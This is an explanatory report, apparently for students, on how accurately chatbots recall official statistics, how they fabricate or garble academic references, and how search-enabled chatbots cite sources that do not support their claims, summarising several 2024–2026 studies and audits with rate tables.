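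The two studies roughly agree on unemployment and inflation but conflict on GDP. The most likely reason is that "GDP growth" can refer to two different numbers. In one of their tests, Lopez-Lira and colleagues describe it as growth compared with the same quarter a year earlier, while Crane and colleagues used the annualized rate for a single quarter. If output grows by 0.2%, 1.2%, 0.3% and 0.8% in four successive quarters, the annualized rates range from 0.8% to 4.9%, while growth over the whole year is 2.5%. Misjudging one quarter's growth by 0.25 points shifts its annualized rate by about a point, but shifts the yearly rate by only about 0.25. If Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the yearly rate throughout, that alone could explain most of the gap between the two studies.

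Lopez-Lira and colleagues asked for the first published figure, which the press repeats most. When Crane and colleagues did the same, their model's error for the 2010s fell from 1.07 to 0.55 points. Lopez-Lira and colleagues also tested a different model, left out the decades before 1990, and used a plain average of the errors, which gives less weight to large misses. Crane and colleagues suggest that the choice of model or the wording of the questions may explain some of the difference in results.

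GPT-4o recalled some statistics much less accurately than others. For the monthly change in the number of jobs, its average error was 66% over the whole period, although it made almost no errors for the last nine years. For share prices from 2014 to 2023, its average error was about 3% for the group of largest companies and 15% for the group of smallest. These prices are the same kind of number and come from the same country, so the difference supports the idea that recall depends on how often other texts mention a figure.

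GPT-4o's average error on unemployment rose from 0.03 points for months before its training data ended to 0.26 points for months after. It still answered all 17 questions about the later months.

### Whether a model can tell which figures it knows

GPT-4o's confidence in its answers would give a student little help in spotting wrong figures for GDP growth or unemployment. Lopez-Lira and colleagues had the model rate its confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. A useful rating would fall as the error grew. For GDP growth, the rating showed only a weak tendency to fall (a correlation of −0.27, where −1 would be perfect), and for unemployment it tended to rise slightly.

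Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this more closely in *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, using 2,226 facts about American economic figures, share prices and interest rate decisions from 1999 to 2026. Two of the researchers had also worked on *The Memorization Problem*. For most facts, a model chose between four values. In a separate question, each option paired a value with a statement that the model either knew the answer or was guessing.

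Many economic figures barely change from month to month, so a model can often pick the right value by repeating the previous month's. Qian and colleagues excluded such cases when measuring accuracy and adjusted for interest rates usually staying the same. With these changes, random guessing would score about 27%.

GPT-5 chose the correct value for 76% of the remaining facts, but marked only 38% of the full set as known. It was right on 95% of the facts it marked as known and still right on 61% of those it marked as guesses. In one case it marked Intel's share price at the end of January 2021 as unknown and then picked the exact figure, $55.51. The small open model Qwen3-8B erred in the opposite direction, marking 71% of the facts as known but getting only 38% of those right.

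So "I know this value" was good evidence from one model and nearly worthless from another, and a student can't tell which kind of chatbot is answering without checking some of its figures. The test probably also overstates how well the models recall statistics, because it showed them the right number among the options. Qian and colleagues also used only US data, which other studies suggest models recall best.

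Some models also misstate when their knowledge ends. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to chance on information from after mid-2021, but the model still reported having knowledge up to early 2023. Its developer gives December 2023 as the end of its training data. If a model's official cutoff date is later than a figure's publication, a student can conclude only that the figure could have been in the training data.

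### Which remembered figures are likely to be right

Chatbots are most likely to be right about headline rates that change slowly, are at least a few years old, and describe a much-reported country, such as American unemployment in 2015. They are also reasonably likely to give the right yearly growth rate for a large economy, if the student and the chatbot use the same measure of growth. They are much less likely to be right about figures for a county, for a country that gets little coverage, or from deep inside one survey report. The same is true of volatile quarterly figures, figures that an agency has revised, and anything from the last year or so before the model's training text ends. Essay topics often call for figures that chatbots are less likely to get right. For example, the share of 15-to-17-year-olds who skip breakfast in one city is much more like the Nigerian survey data than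 the US unemployment rate.

A decimal place doesn't show whether a model has stored a figure. Official statistics usually appear with decimals in the training text, so the model predicts decimals either way. When Crane and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet for GDP growth in the same quarter ten times, the standard deviation of its answers averaged about 0.8 percentage points, so the digit after the decimal point in any one answer was close to arbitrary. For Norland, "somewhere between 2% and 3%" looks less like a statistic than 2.6%, but it would have been a better answer.

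## Invented and garbled references

When a student asks a chatbot for the source of a figure it gave and it answers from memory, the model writes the reference as it wrote the figure, one likely piece after another. Suppose the student wants a journal article on breakfast and school marks in Norland. The model might start with the surname of a nutrition researcher, because that name often appears near the word "breakfast" in the training text. It adds a co-author and a year, then a title that suits both the names and the question. The title makes some journals more likely than others, and the journal and year suggest a volume number. Many publishers' DOIs follow a regular pattern, so the model can also predict a string with the right beginning and length. Each piece fits the ones before it, but the model doesn't check whether a single paper has all of them.

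Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, analysed one invented reference. GPT-4.1 was asked to suggest recent papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It cited a paper that does not exist, "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors, a journal, a volume and page numbers. Some of the surnames came from one real study and the start of the title from another. The journal was real, and the model made up the rest.

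### What a model remembers of a paper

Niimi then had GPT-4.1 suggest five papers on each of 20 computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were completely correct, 68 described real papers with some wrong details, and 17 described papers that did not exist. References were more accurate when many other works had cited the paper. At around 90 citations, the model began to shift from making up details to recalling them, but its accuracy still varied widely. It usually reproduced a reference almost word for word only when the paper had more than about 1,200 citations.

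The title and first author became reliable at lower citation counts than the co-authors and journal name, which were mostly wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. The year was no more accurate for famous papers than for obscure ones, and Niimi suspects that the model estimates it from when the topic was popular. Fame can also cause errors. GPT-4.1 added the phrase "A Review and New Perspectives" to the title of a computer science paper with over 19,000 citations, probably because several well-known papers on the subject have similar titles.

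These results may explain why models garble references to papers that, as Kalai and colleagues noted, appear in many places. Those places mainly give the title and the first author. Few texts other than reference lists give all the co-authors and the page numbers.

In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in 108,000 references from nine small open models. Author lists were the least accurate part in nearly every test. When the researchers requested 15 references at once, no model got more than 14% of the author lists right. Accuracy was higher when they requested five, and highest for the first two references in a list. Citation style made no measurable difference to accuracy.

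The researchers also trained simple programs to detect wrong details in references by examining one model's internal activity. A program trained to detect wrong author names did little better than chance on titles or years, which suggests that these errors arise separately inside the model.

### Twenty-six models and a missing reference

Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the broadest recent test in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and told 26 models to supply it in full, with a DOI or PubMed identifier. The models came from eight developers, dated from March 2023 to May 2026, and could not search the web. The removed reference was real in 19 of the passages, and in the other 50 it was one the researchers had found to be fabricated.

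They sorted the 24,518 responses into four classes:

| Class | Meaning | Share of responses |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiable | The title is real, and at least one identifier leads to that paper | 30.9% |
| Partial match | The title is real, but no identifier leads to that paper | 12.0% |
| Fabricated | The title matches nothing in four large indexes | 55.4% |
| Declined | The model refused to supply a reference | 1.7% |

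A verifiable reference can still be garbled. Only 14.9% of all responses named a real paper and gave the right journal, year and authors. Another 28% named a real paper but got some other detail wrong.

Topaz and colleagues counted a reference to any real paper as correct, even if it was not the original paper. They did not check whether the paper supported the passage, so some of the references they counted as correct may have been useless to a writer.

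Fabrication ranged from 10.2% of responses for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a very small model. The five models released in 2026 together fabricated 35.3% of their references and got every field right in 31.8% of responses. One of the five, Mistral Small, produced about half of these fabrications. The table shows some of the better-known models. Its last column gives the share of verifiable references with the right authors, and the other figures are percentages of all responses.

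| Model | Released | Fabricated | Partial match | Verifiable | Declined | Authors right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | March 2023 | 61.2 | 14.4 | 24.2 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 35.9 | 17.0 | 47.1 | 0.0 | 29.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 50.6 | 14.8 | 34.6 | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 13.0 | 7.8 | 76.6 | 2.6 | 28.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 36.4 | 10.7 | 52.3 | 0.5 | 59.7 |
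| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 18.5 | 3.5 | 77.6 | 0.3 | 78.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 14.5 | 9.4 | 75.8 | 0.2 | 68.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May 2026 | 10.2 | 2.9 | 34.8 | 52.1 | 73.5 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score, with every field right in 54.6% of its responses. GPT-5.5 scored 48.1%, but the margins of error overlap, so their order could be chance. The test does not include the newest models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, which may do better.

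The models hardly ever repeated the fabrications that had stood in the 50 passages. They usually made up new ones.

### Real papers with invented co-authors

Among the verifiable references, 97.1% had the right journal and 95.8% the right year, but only 51.7% had the right authors. Typically, the model got the first author right and invented the others. Topaz and colleagues accepted lists that stopped early with "et al.", so the errors were wrong names, not just missing ones.

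Two models that find real papers equally often can differ greatly in how often they name the right authors. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each gave verifiable references in about 77% of responses. Claude Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%.

Chatbots can also give a real paper the wrong identifier. One model gave the exact title of a study of fat tissue and heart disease with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. Another gave the title of a real immunotherapy paper with the identifier of an economics paper. In both cases, a search for the title would still find the real paper.

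Recognizing the authors' names does little to show that a reference is correct. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of papers on computing education, describes a reference with a real title and the right conference but entirely wrong authors, all prominent in the field. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that real researchers credited with nonexistent papers had published 68.8% more than those named in comparable real references. Chatbots can also get uncommon names wrong. In a test Szeider (2026) reports in *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations*, a model that could search the web changed "Ma'mon Abu Hammad" to "Manal Abu Hammad".

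### How declining changes the fabrication rate

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of the 26 models, but it declined 52.1% of requests. It gave fabricated answers to 10.2% of all requests, or 21.3% of those it answered.

GPT-5.5 almost never declined, so its rate is 14.5% either way. Over many requests, a student would collect fewer fabricated references from Claude Opus 4.8 than from GPT-5.5, but any given reference is slightly less likely to be fabricated if it came from GPT-5.5.

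Claude Opus 4.8 declined half the requests, but still invented a fifth of the references it gave. If it had declined exactly the requests it couldn't answer with a suitable real paper, almost none of its references would have been invented. Declining is useful but rare among the other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of requests, and each of the other 24 models declined less than 3%.

### Why other tests give different rates

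*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models by having them list papers in 40 fields of computer science, and checked about 332,000 references. The share of invalid references, meaning those whose titles did not closely match that of any real paper, ranged from 14.2% to 94.9% across models. Because the researchers compared only titles, a reference with a real title but invented co-authors counted as valid.

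Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, mostly small or mid-range, for at least eight papers on a topic in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine or AI. Each reference got a score out of 100 that combined title, authors and year, and anything below 80 counted as a hallucination. Hallucination rates ranged from 11.4% to 56.8%. Lowering the threshold to 65 reduced them to between 9.3% and 23.8%. Most of the failures were therefore recognizable versions of real papers, and only 6% resembled nothing in the databases.

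All three tests included DeepSeek-V3.1, which failed 14% of the time in Xu and colleagues' test, 29% in Naser's and 44% in Topaz and colleagues'. Different subjects and scoring rules explain some of that spread, but differences in what the model was asked for probably explain more. A model asked for any papers in a field can choose famous ones, while a model asked to fill a citation gap in a particular passage needs a paper on one narrow point.

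In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (Mobini, Algaba and Ginis, 2026), the model was also free to choose which references to suggest. Without search, GPT-5.5 suggested 20 references for each of 1,000 published papers. At low reasoning effort, the researchers matched 78.3% of the references to real works and found no acceptable match for 12.4%. At high effort, the figures were 84.8% and 6.8%. The share with correct details rose from 61% to 72%. A student who has to rely on a chatbot's memory should therefore choose the mode that reasons for longer, but more than a quarter of the references would still need correcting or discarding.

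Older fabrication rates still circulate. Walters and Wilder (2023), as Naser recounts, had two models write short literature reviews and found that 55% of GPT-3.5's references and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. The small gap between that 18% and GPT-5.5's 14.5% doesn't show that little has changed, because the tasks were different. Topaz and colleagues gave the models the same task, and GPT-3.5 Turbo fabricated 61.2% of its references, the OpenAI flagships of 2024 and 2025 between 36% and 38%, and GPT-5.5 14.5%. Newer models don't always do better, however: in Naser's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 did worse than its predecessor, with 56.8% against 48.8%. The test required eight papers, which may have hurt a model that sometimes declines requests.

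### Obscure, specialized and recent subjects

Naser describes an experiment by Linardon and colleagues (2025) in which GPT-4o supplied references on mental health. The model fabricated 6% of the references on major depression but 28–29% of those on less familiar conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

The rate also varies by field. In Naser's test, it was 26.6% for AI research and 50.1% for structural engineering, which publishes more of its work behind paywalls. Xu and colleagues found an average of 28.8% for research on language processing and 80.2% for research on digital libraries. Both results fit the idea that models better recall papers that are discussed often in their training text, though the researchers could not inspect that text in either study.

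Chatbots make the most errors in references to recent papers. In Xu and colleagues' test, 27.6% of references dated 2000 were invalid, compared with 98.8% of those dated 2025. The models had little or no training text from 2025 but still gave that year in references. Naser found hallucination rates of 74.1% for requests for "recent" papers and 55.0% for requests for "seminal" ones. Both rates are oddly high compared with the 42% average for the whole audit, and Naser does not explain why. All ten models did worse on recent papers, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its size.

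Teachers often ask for sources from the last five years, and essay topics are often local. A request for recent research on school breakfasts in one Norland city combines both difficulties.

### Asking again, or asking another model

Because a model assembles a fabricated reference from likely pieces, it tends to produce a different one next time. When a model in Naser's audit gave the same reference in at least two of three attempts, the databases confirmed it 88.9% of the time, compared with 28.6% for references that appeared only once. Agreement between models was an even better sign that a reference was real. When at least three models named the same work, the databases confirmed it 95.6% of the time. But some of Naser's prompts gave the models a list of real papers to choose from. If the counts include those prompts, repetition looks like stronger evidence than it is.

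Models did poorly when asked directly whether a reference was real. Xu and colleagues showed their 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid. The average model judged 38 correctly, while guessing would get about 50 right. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better, especially in products that search properly.

### Fabricated references in published papers

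Fabricated references turn up in student essays, but researchers have done their largest counts on published papers. In a letter to *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz and another group of colleagues reported an audit of about 2.5 million biomedical papers from January 2023 to mid-February 2026. They found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) gives the trend:

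| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

Most of the papers with fabricated references had only one or two, but in one paper 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Review articles, which students often use as a starting point, had a rate of fabricated references 57% higher than other papers. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers at the time of the audit, according to Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations*.

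The risk for any single reference is still tiny. The researchers checked 97.1 million references and found that about one in 24,000 was fabricated. That is a minimum, because they checked only references with a PubMed identifier, which references to nonexistent papers often lack. They could not establish how many of the fabrications came from chatbots.

Zhao and colleagues used a less strict method and got much higher numbers. They searched for the titles of 111 million references and measured how much the share without a match had risen since before ChatGPT. They attribute only this increase to AI, because the earlier share reflects ordinary mistakes and gaps in the databases. By August 2025, the increase amounted to 0.27% of references in PubMed Central, the archive that the *Lancet* audit also used, and 1.91% in SSRN, a repository of working papers in social science and law. For PubMed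 Central, that is about 8,000 references in one month, twice as many as the *Lancet* audit found in three years. The researchers can't tell from this method which individual references are fabricated, and they assume that ordinary mistakes did not become more common.

Peer review removes few hallucinated references. Zhao and colleagues tracked 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references and estimate that 85.3% of the hallucinated ones remained in the published versions.

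A failed search can also make real references look fabricated. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in 50 survey papers on language models could not be found. A second check traced most of that figure to faults in the checking software. It found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references (0.14%), 11 of them in two papers.

Xu and colleagues had sixteen assistants check 2,530 doubtful references from 56,381 papers at eight computer science conferences, which took about a month. The assistants confirmed 739 invalid references in 604 papers, and nobody could trace 603 of those references. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025. Some of the untraceable references predate ChatGPT, so people must have introduced them.

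Once a wrong reference is in print, other authors copy it. Xu and colleagues found 16 papers that cited the machine-learning study AugMix under the same wrong title. The error probably came from a website's "cite" button, not from a chatbot. They also found a reference that Google Scholar listed only because other papers had cited it, with no sign of the paper itself. Columbia Nursing reports that other papers already cite some of the fabricated medical references. A student may therefore find a chatbot's reference in a real, peer-reviewed article and still have no evidence that the cited work exists.

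## What goes wrong when the chatbot searches the web

A chatbot that searches the web rarely needs to make up a reference, because it can copy the title and address of a page it has just found. But the page may be the wrong one for the question, or the sentence beside the link may not match the page. These errors are harder to spot than an invented paper because the source is real.

### From question to linked answer

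Suppose a student asks a chatbot, "What share of teenagers in Norland skip breakfast?" Most chatbots follow roughly the same steps to find an answer, and a sound figure can become wrong at each step.

The model first turns the question into search queries. "Norland teenagers breakfast survey" would work well. "Teenagers skipping breakfast statistics" leaves out the country and will probably bring up American figures. The student didn't mention a year, so the query may not contain one either.

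The search engine then returns a ranked list of pages. The institute's report, a PDF that few sites link to, can end up below a newspaper article, a cereal maker's blog and a forum thread that all repeat its number, because the search engine doesn't rank pages by who first produced a figure. Some chatbots cite such pages often. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) collected the links in three models' answers to questions written by experts. Reddit, a discussion site, accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links and less than 1% of the other models'. Old pages can also rank above new ones. If the institute had run an earlier survey in 2016 and found 24%, ten years of links might point to that result.

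Web pages and reports are often too long to use whole, so the software usually gives the model only the passages that look relevant. This causes the most trouble with tables. A row that reads "Total: 31" means little without its column heading, and the definition of skipping breakfast may be in a footnote 20 pages earlier. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) notes that the short extracts search engines return can miss evidence in tables, figures and footnotes. The paper is discussing fact-checking programs, but a chatbot that works from the same extracts has the same problem.

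Next, the model writes the answer from these passages and from what it learned in training. It may leave out a definition or combine figures that aren't comparable. The 2016 survey might have asked pupils only about that morning, while the 2023 survey asked about a whole school week. Both percentages would be real, but they wouldn't show a rise from 24% to 31%, because the surveys asked different questions.

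Finally, the chatbot attaches links to its sentences. It may pick the wrong page from those it retrieved, or write an address that doesn't work.

| Step | What the student might read | What the linked page would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the query | "38% of teenagers skip breakfast" | The figure is American |
| Retrieving pages | "24% of Norland's teenagers skip breakfast" | The survey dates from 2016 |
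| Selecting passages | "31% of Norland's teenagers never eat breakfast" | The definition, if the page gives it |
| Writing the answer | "Breakfast-skipping rose from 24% to 31%" | Only one of the two figures is there |
| Attaching links | "31% of pupils skipped breakfast", with a link to the institute's home page | The figure is not there |

A student who opens the link and searches for the number will catch the errors in the last two rows. In the first three rows, the number is on the page, so the student has to read the text around it to find the error.

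### Where search works well

Search helps most when a question has one short answer that many pages give. SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions, and o4-mini got over three quarters of them wrong from memory. Fan and colleagues note that GPT-5 scored 95.1% on the same set with search and extra reasoning. About 3% of the test's own answers are wrong, so a model can hardly score much higher.

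Search also narrows the gap between chatbots. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists scores for three models from late 2025:

| Model | Accuracy from memory | Accuracy with search |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.6% | 73.2% |

The two columns come from separate tests, so the differences between them only partly reflect the effect of search. Still, the best and worst of these models were 46 points apart when they answered from memory and 11 points apart when they used search. A student who turns search on has less reason to worry about which chatbot to use.

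A percentage from one agency's report is harder to find because few web pages include it. Students also tend to ask for a paragraph of claims with a source for each, rather than a single number, and chatbots do much worse at that.

### Links that lead nowhere

Links that don't open are the easiest fault to measure. Rao and colleagues tested the links that ten models and research agents gave for 100 research queries in English and Chinese. A research agent is a chatbot mode, often sold as "deep research", that runs many searches and writes a long report with links.

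When a link was dead, the researchers looked for its address in the Wayback Machine, which has saved copies of web pages since the 1990s. A saved copy showed that the page had once existed and had since moved or disappeared. If there was no copy, they counted the link as invented. Across the ten systems, 5–18% of links were dead and 3–13% were invented. The table shows five of the systems.

| System | Links per query | Dead links | Of all links, invented |
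|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, research agent | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| OpenAI's research agent | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 16 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 17 | 8.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-4o with search | 4 | 8.8% | 8.8% |

At these rates, an average report from Google's agent contained about 15 invented links, and one from OpenAI's agent contained one or two. Rao and colleagues conclude that research agents invent links more often than ordinary chatbots with search, 10.7% of the time compared with 4.8%. But nearly three quarters of the agents' links came from Google's product, and OpenAI's agent did better than most of the ordinary chatbots. The result may therefore reflect Google's design more than research agents in general.

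Oddly, chatbots invent web addresses even when they can search. Rao and colleagues suspect that the agents blend patterns from several retrieved pages into an address that looks right, much as a model answering from memory assembles a reference. Every dead link from GPT-4o and three other OpenAI models was invented. That could be because the models wrote some addresses without retrieving the pages, but the researchers couldn't see inside the products to check.

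Dead links were more common in some subjects than in others. In the larger set of expert questions, 5.4% of links were dead for business and 11.4% for theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest spread, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in healthcare and medicine. More links did not mean better ones. GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per question and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 11, but GPT-5.1's links were dead twice as often.

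These figures are approximate. The archive lacks copies of many real pages, and the method counts such a page as invented once it goes offline. The study also left out pages that block automated visitors, including many on academic publishers' sites. The models it tested date from 2024 and 2025.

Dead links are also the easiest part of the problem for developers to fix. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a small program to test their own links, fewer than 1% of the links in the final answers were confirmed dead. But such a program checks only whether a page opens, so it would pass a link to the Norland institute's home page.

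### Real sources that do not support the claim

HalluHard, a benchmark Fan and colleagues published in February 2026, tests whether sources support the claims attached to them. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. One asks how protein kinase inhibitors (a class of cancer drugs) work and which targets they act on. After the chatbot's first answer, another language model plays the user and asks two follow-up questions. Each time, the chatbot is instructed to cite a source for every factual claim.

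For the first three subjects, the researchers randomly selected up to five claims from each answer, and an automated judge looked up the sources. The judge could read full texts, including PDFs. For each claim, it checked separately whether the source existed with the details as cited and whether the source supported the claim. A claim that failed either test counted as a hallucination, so the hallucination rate here is the share of checked claims that failed.

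In one example from the paper, a chatbot cited the SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers diverse topics and "time-sensitive knowledge". The citation was correct, and SimpleQA does cover diverse topics, but it uses questions whose answers should not change over time. A student who checked only that the reference was correct would have missed the error.

Averaged over the four subjects, Claude Opus 4.5 had a hallucination rate of 60.0% without search and 30.2% with it. GPT-5.2, in its thinking mode, went from 53.8% to 38.2%. These were the best models tested, though newer ones have since replaced both. The averages are a little awkward, because for programming the judge graded whole answers instead of single claims. The questions about research papers are closer to what students ask, and there the two kinds of failure come apart:

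| Model | Search | Faulty reference | Claim not supported | Either fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | No | 38.6% | 83.9% | 84.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | 7.0% | 29.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | No | 28.1% | 73.8% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Yes | 6.4% | 51.6% | 52.6% |

Search reduced faulty references to about 7% for both models. Unsupported claims also fell but remained far more common. GPT-5.2's sources still failed to support half of its claims.

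Part of the reason may be that many research papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the links they retrieved. A model that can't open a paper may have only its title and a short extract, and fill in the rest. Official statistics are often published as PDFs too, so chatbots that can't open them may have the same problem. Claude also cited encyclopedias much more often, while GPT-5.2 more often cited research papers, which teachers prefer. Fan and colleagues think this difference explains much of why GPT-5.2 did worse.

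Search did not always help. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate was slightly higher with search (35.6%) than without it (33.5%), and on programming questions, Claude Opus 4.5's rate rose from 25.7% to 29.0% with search.

Outside programming, hallucination rates tended to rise from the first answer in a conversation to the third. The model generates each reply from the whole conversation, including its own mistakes, and between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references in first answers turned up again later. A student who asks follow-up questions about a doubtful source may be building on an error. Starting a new conversation at least removes the earlier text.

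Fan and colleagues also ran a smaller test with short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. The models often declined to answer questions about the invented ones. They did worse on the obscure ones, which they had learned a little about in training, but not enough to answer the questions. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* calls this a "dangerous middle zone", in which models fill in missing details with the most likely ones. Little-read survey reports would often be in this zone.

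HalluHard's rates don't carry over directly to a student's essay. The researchers wanted questions that would stay difficult even with search, and half of the research questions came from papers with 30 citations or fewer. An unsupported claim can also be true if another source supports it. The judge makes mistakes too. On a sample of about 120 claims, it agreed with human readers 87.9% of the time about whether a source supported a claim, while two human readers agreed with each other 92.5% of the time. Errors at that rate could shift the results by several points, but they couldn't reduce 30% or 50% to a small number.

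The human readers needed around ten hours to check those 120 claims, or about five minutes each. They were postgraduates reading academic papers, which is slow work. Even so, their time gives an idea of how much work teachers are asking for when they tell a class to check every claim.

### Audits of the products people use

Researchers usually test models through developer interfaces. Journalists, fact-checkers and consumer groups have instead asked chatbots questions the way the public would, mostly about news and everyday life.

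The largest of these audits is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), from the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC. Journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They checked accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the answer separated opinion from fact. Almost half of the answers had at least one significant issue. A third had serious sourcing problems, and a fifth had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated information. In one case, Perplexity said surrogacy was illegal in the Czech Republic, where no law regulates it.

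Tech Brew (2025) gives the results for each product:

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Sourcing problem |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

The overall figure, 45%, therefore owes a lot to Gemini, whose answers often gave no source at all. The other three chatbots average 34%.

Press coverage can omit what a figure like this measures. TechSpot's *BBC study finds AI chatbots still get news wrong* reports that around 45% of answers "contain errors". But the 45% includes answers whose only fault was a missing source or missing context, and fewer than half as many answers had major accuracy problems. A chatbot that retrieves TechSpot's article instead of the EBU's page could easily tell a student that chatbots get the facts wrong 45% of the time, and link to an article that supports the claim.

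*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published in October 2026, describes a smaller audit that Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, repeated every day for ten weeks. Each day, its staff asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions, which ranged from simple facts to contested topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They graded the answers on factuality, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency from day to day, and civic responsibility, which includes balance, so an answer could lose marks without being false.

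Many of the answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehoods that circulate about the more sensitive topics. The headline of Disrupts' *AI chatbots fail civic fact tests, Full Fact benchmark finds* omits this. But the chatbots made errors that matter for statistics. They sometimes presented outdated information as current, or missed that a figure or policy had changed. Several also presented rules that apply in one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied in all of it. A student can make the same mistake with a percentage, because England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own schools and health services, so many official figures cover only one of them.

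The audit has only 22 questions, so it is better at showing what kinds of error occur than how often they occur. Repeating the questions daily is unusual, and it can reveal when a chatbot gets an answer wrong one day and right the next.

The British consumer organization Which? also found wrong figures when it tested chatbots on everyday questions. One recurring error it lists is the wrong allowance for Isas, tax-free savings accounts whose yearly limit the government sets and publishes. Perplexity scored highest in that test, and ChatGPT second lowest. The EBU's graders also found the fewest problems in Perplexity's answers, but rated ChatGPT almost level with Copilot.

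None of these rates is a good estimate of how often a student's statistics will be wrong. The right answer to a news question can change overnight, so news audits find many outdated answers, whereas the unemployment rate for 2015 will barely change again. But news also reaches the web as plain prose that search engines index within minutes. And a journalist grading an answer about the news has little reason to ask which age group a percentage covers or how a survey defined its terms, so an answer could pass the EBU's test and still contain a figure that a statistics teacher would reject.

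### Connecting a model to official data

Many of these errors arise because search engines return prose about statistics instead of the statistics themselves. *Knowing When to Ask* (Radhakrishnan, Chen and colleagues, September 2024) describes Google's attempt to avoid this by connecting language models to Data Commons, its free database of public statistics. Data Commons combines figures from the United Nations, census bureaus, health agencies and other bodies, and stores each one with its place, date and source.

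In the first of two methods, researchers trained small models to write a plain-English question beside every number the models produced. A program turned each question into a database lookup, and the reader saw the model's number next to the one from Data Commons.

The smaller model's own value was right 5% of the time, and the larger model's 17%. The value from Data Commons was right about 58% of the time for both. In 27–33% of cases both values were wrong, mostly because the database lacked the exact figure and returned a correct figure from an official source for a similar but different measure.

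The 58% also covers only the cases where the database returned a number. According to Radhakrishnan and colleagues, it did so for just 23–24% of the lookup questions. When it returned none, it was usually because it had no suitable data.

The second method fetched whole tables and gave them to a larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, along with the user's question. About 99% of the roughly 200 numbers in its answers matched the tables. Without the tables, the same model gave only 28 statistics for the same 101 test questions, and 39% of them were right. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the graders checked whether each number matched the table, and a model can correctly copy a number from a table that doesn't answer the question. Again, the database supplied statistics for only 24–29% of the test questions.

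The model was much less reliable when it drew conclusions from the tables, and only 72–76% of those conclusions were sound. For instance, it left out a country that belonged in a top five, and it inferred from a median age of 35 that a place had many young professionals and families. A student who copies a number from such an answer is fairly safe, but the explanation of that number needs to be checked separately.

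Even the answer that the paper uses to illustrate the first method presents an old figure as current. It says renewables "now" provide over 18.71% of the world's energy consumption, but a footnote dates the figure to 2021, three years earlier. The model made this error although the number came from an official database with its date attached.

Google's models were small and are now two years old, and the researchers graded many of the answers themselves, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest. The gaps in Data Commons' coverage may last longer. It had by far the most data on the United States, much less on other wealthy countries, and least on the rest of the world. Models have the same bias when they answer from memory, so in 2024 the database had little data on the countries for which students would have most needed it.

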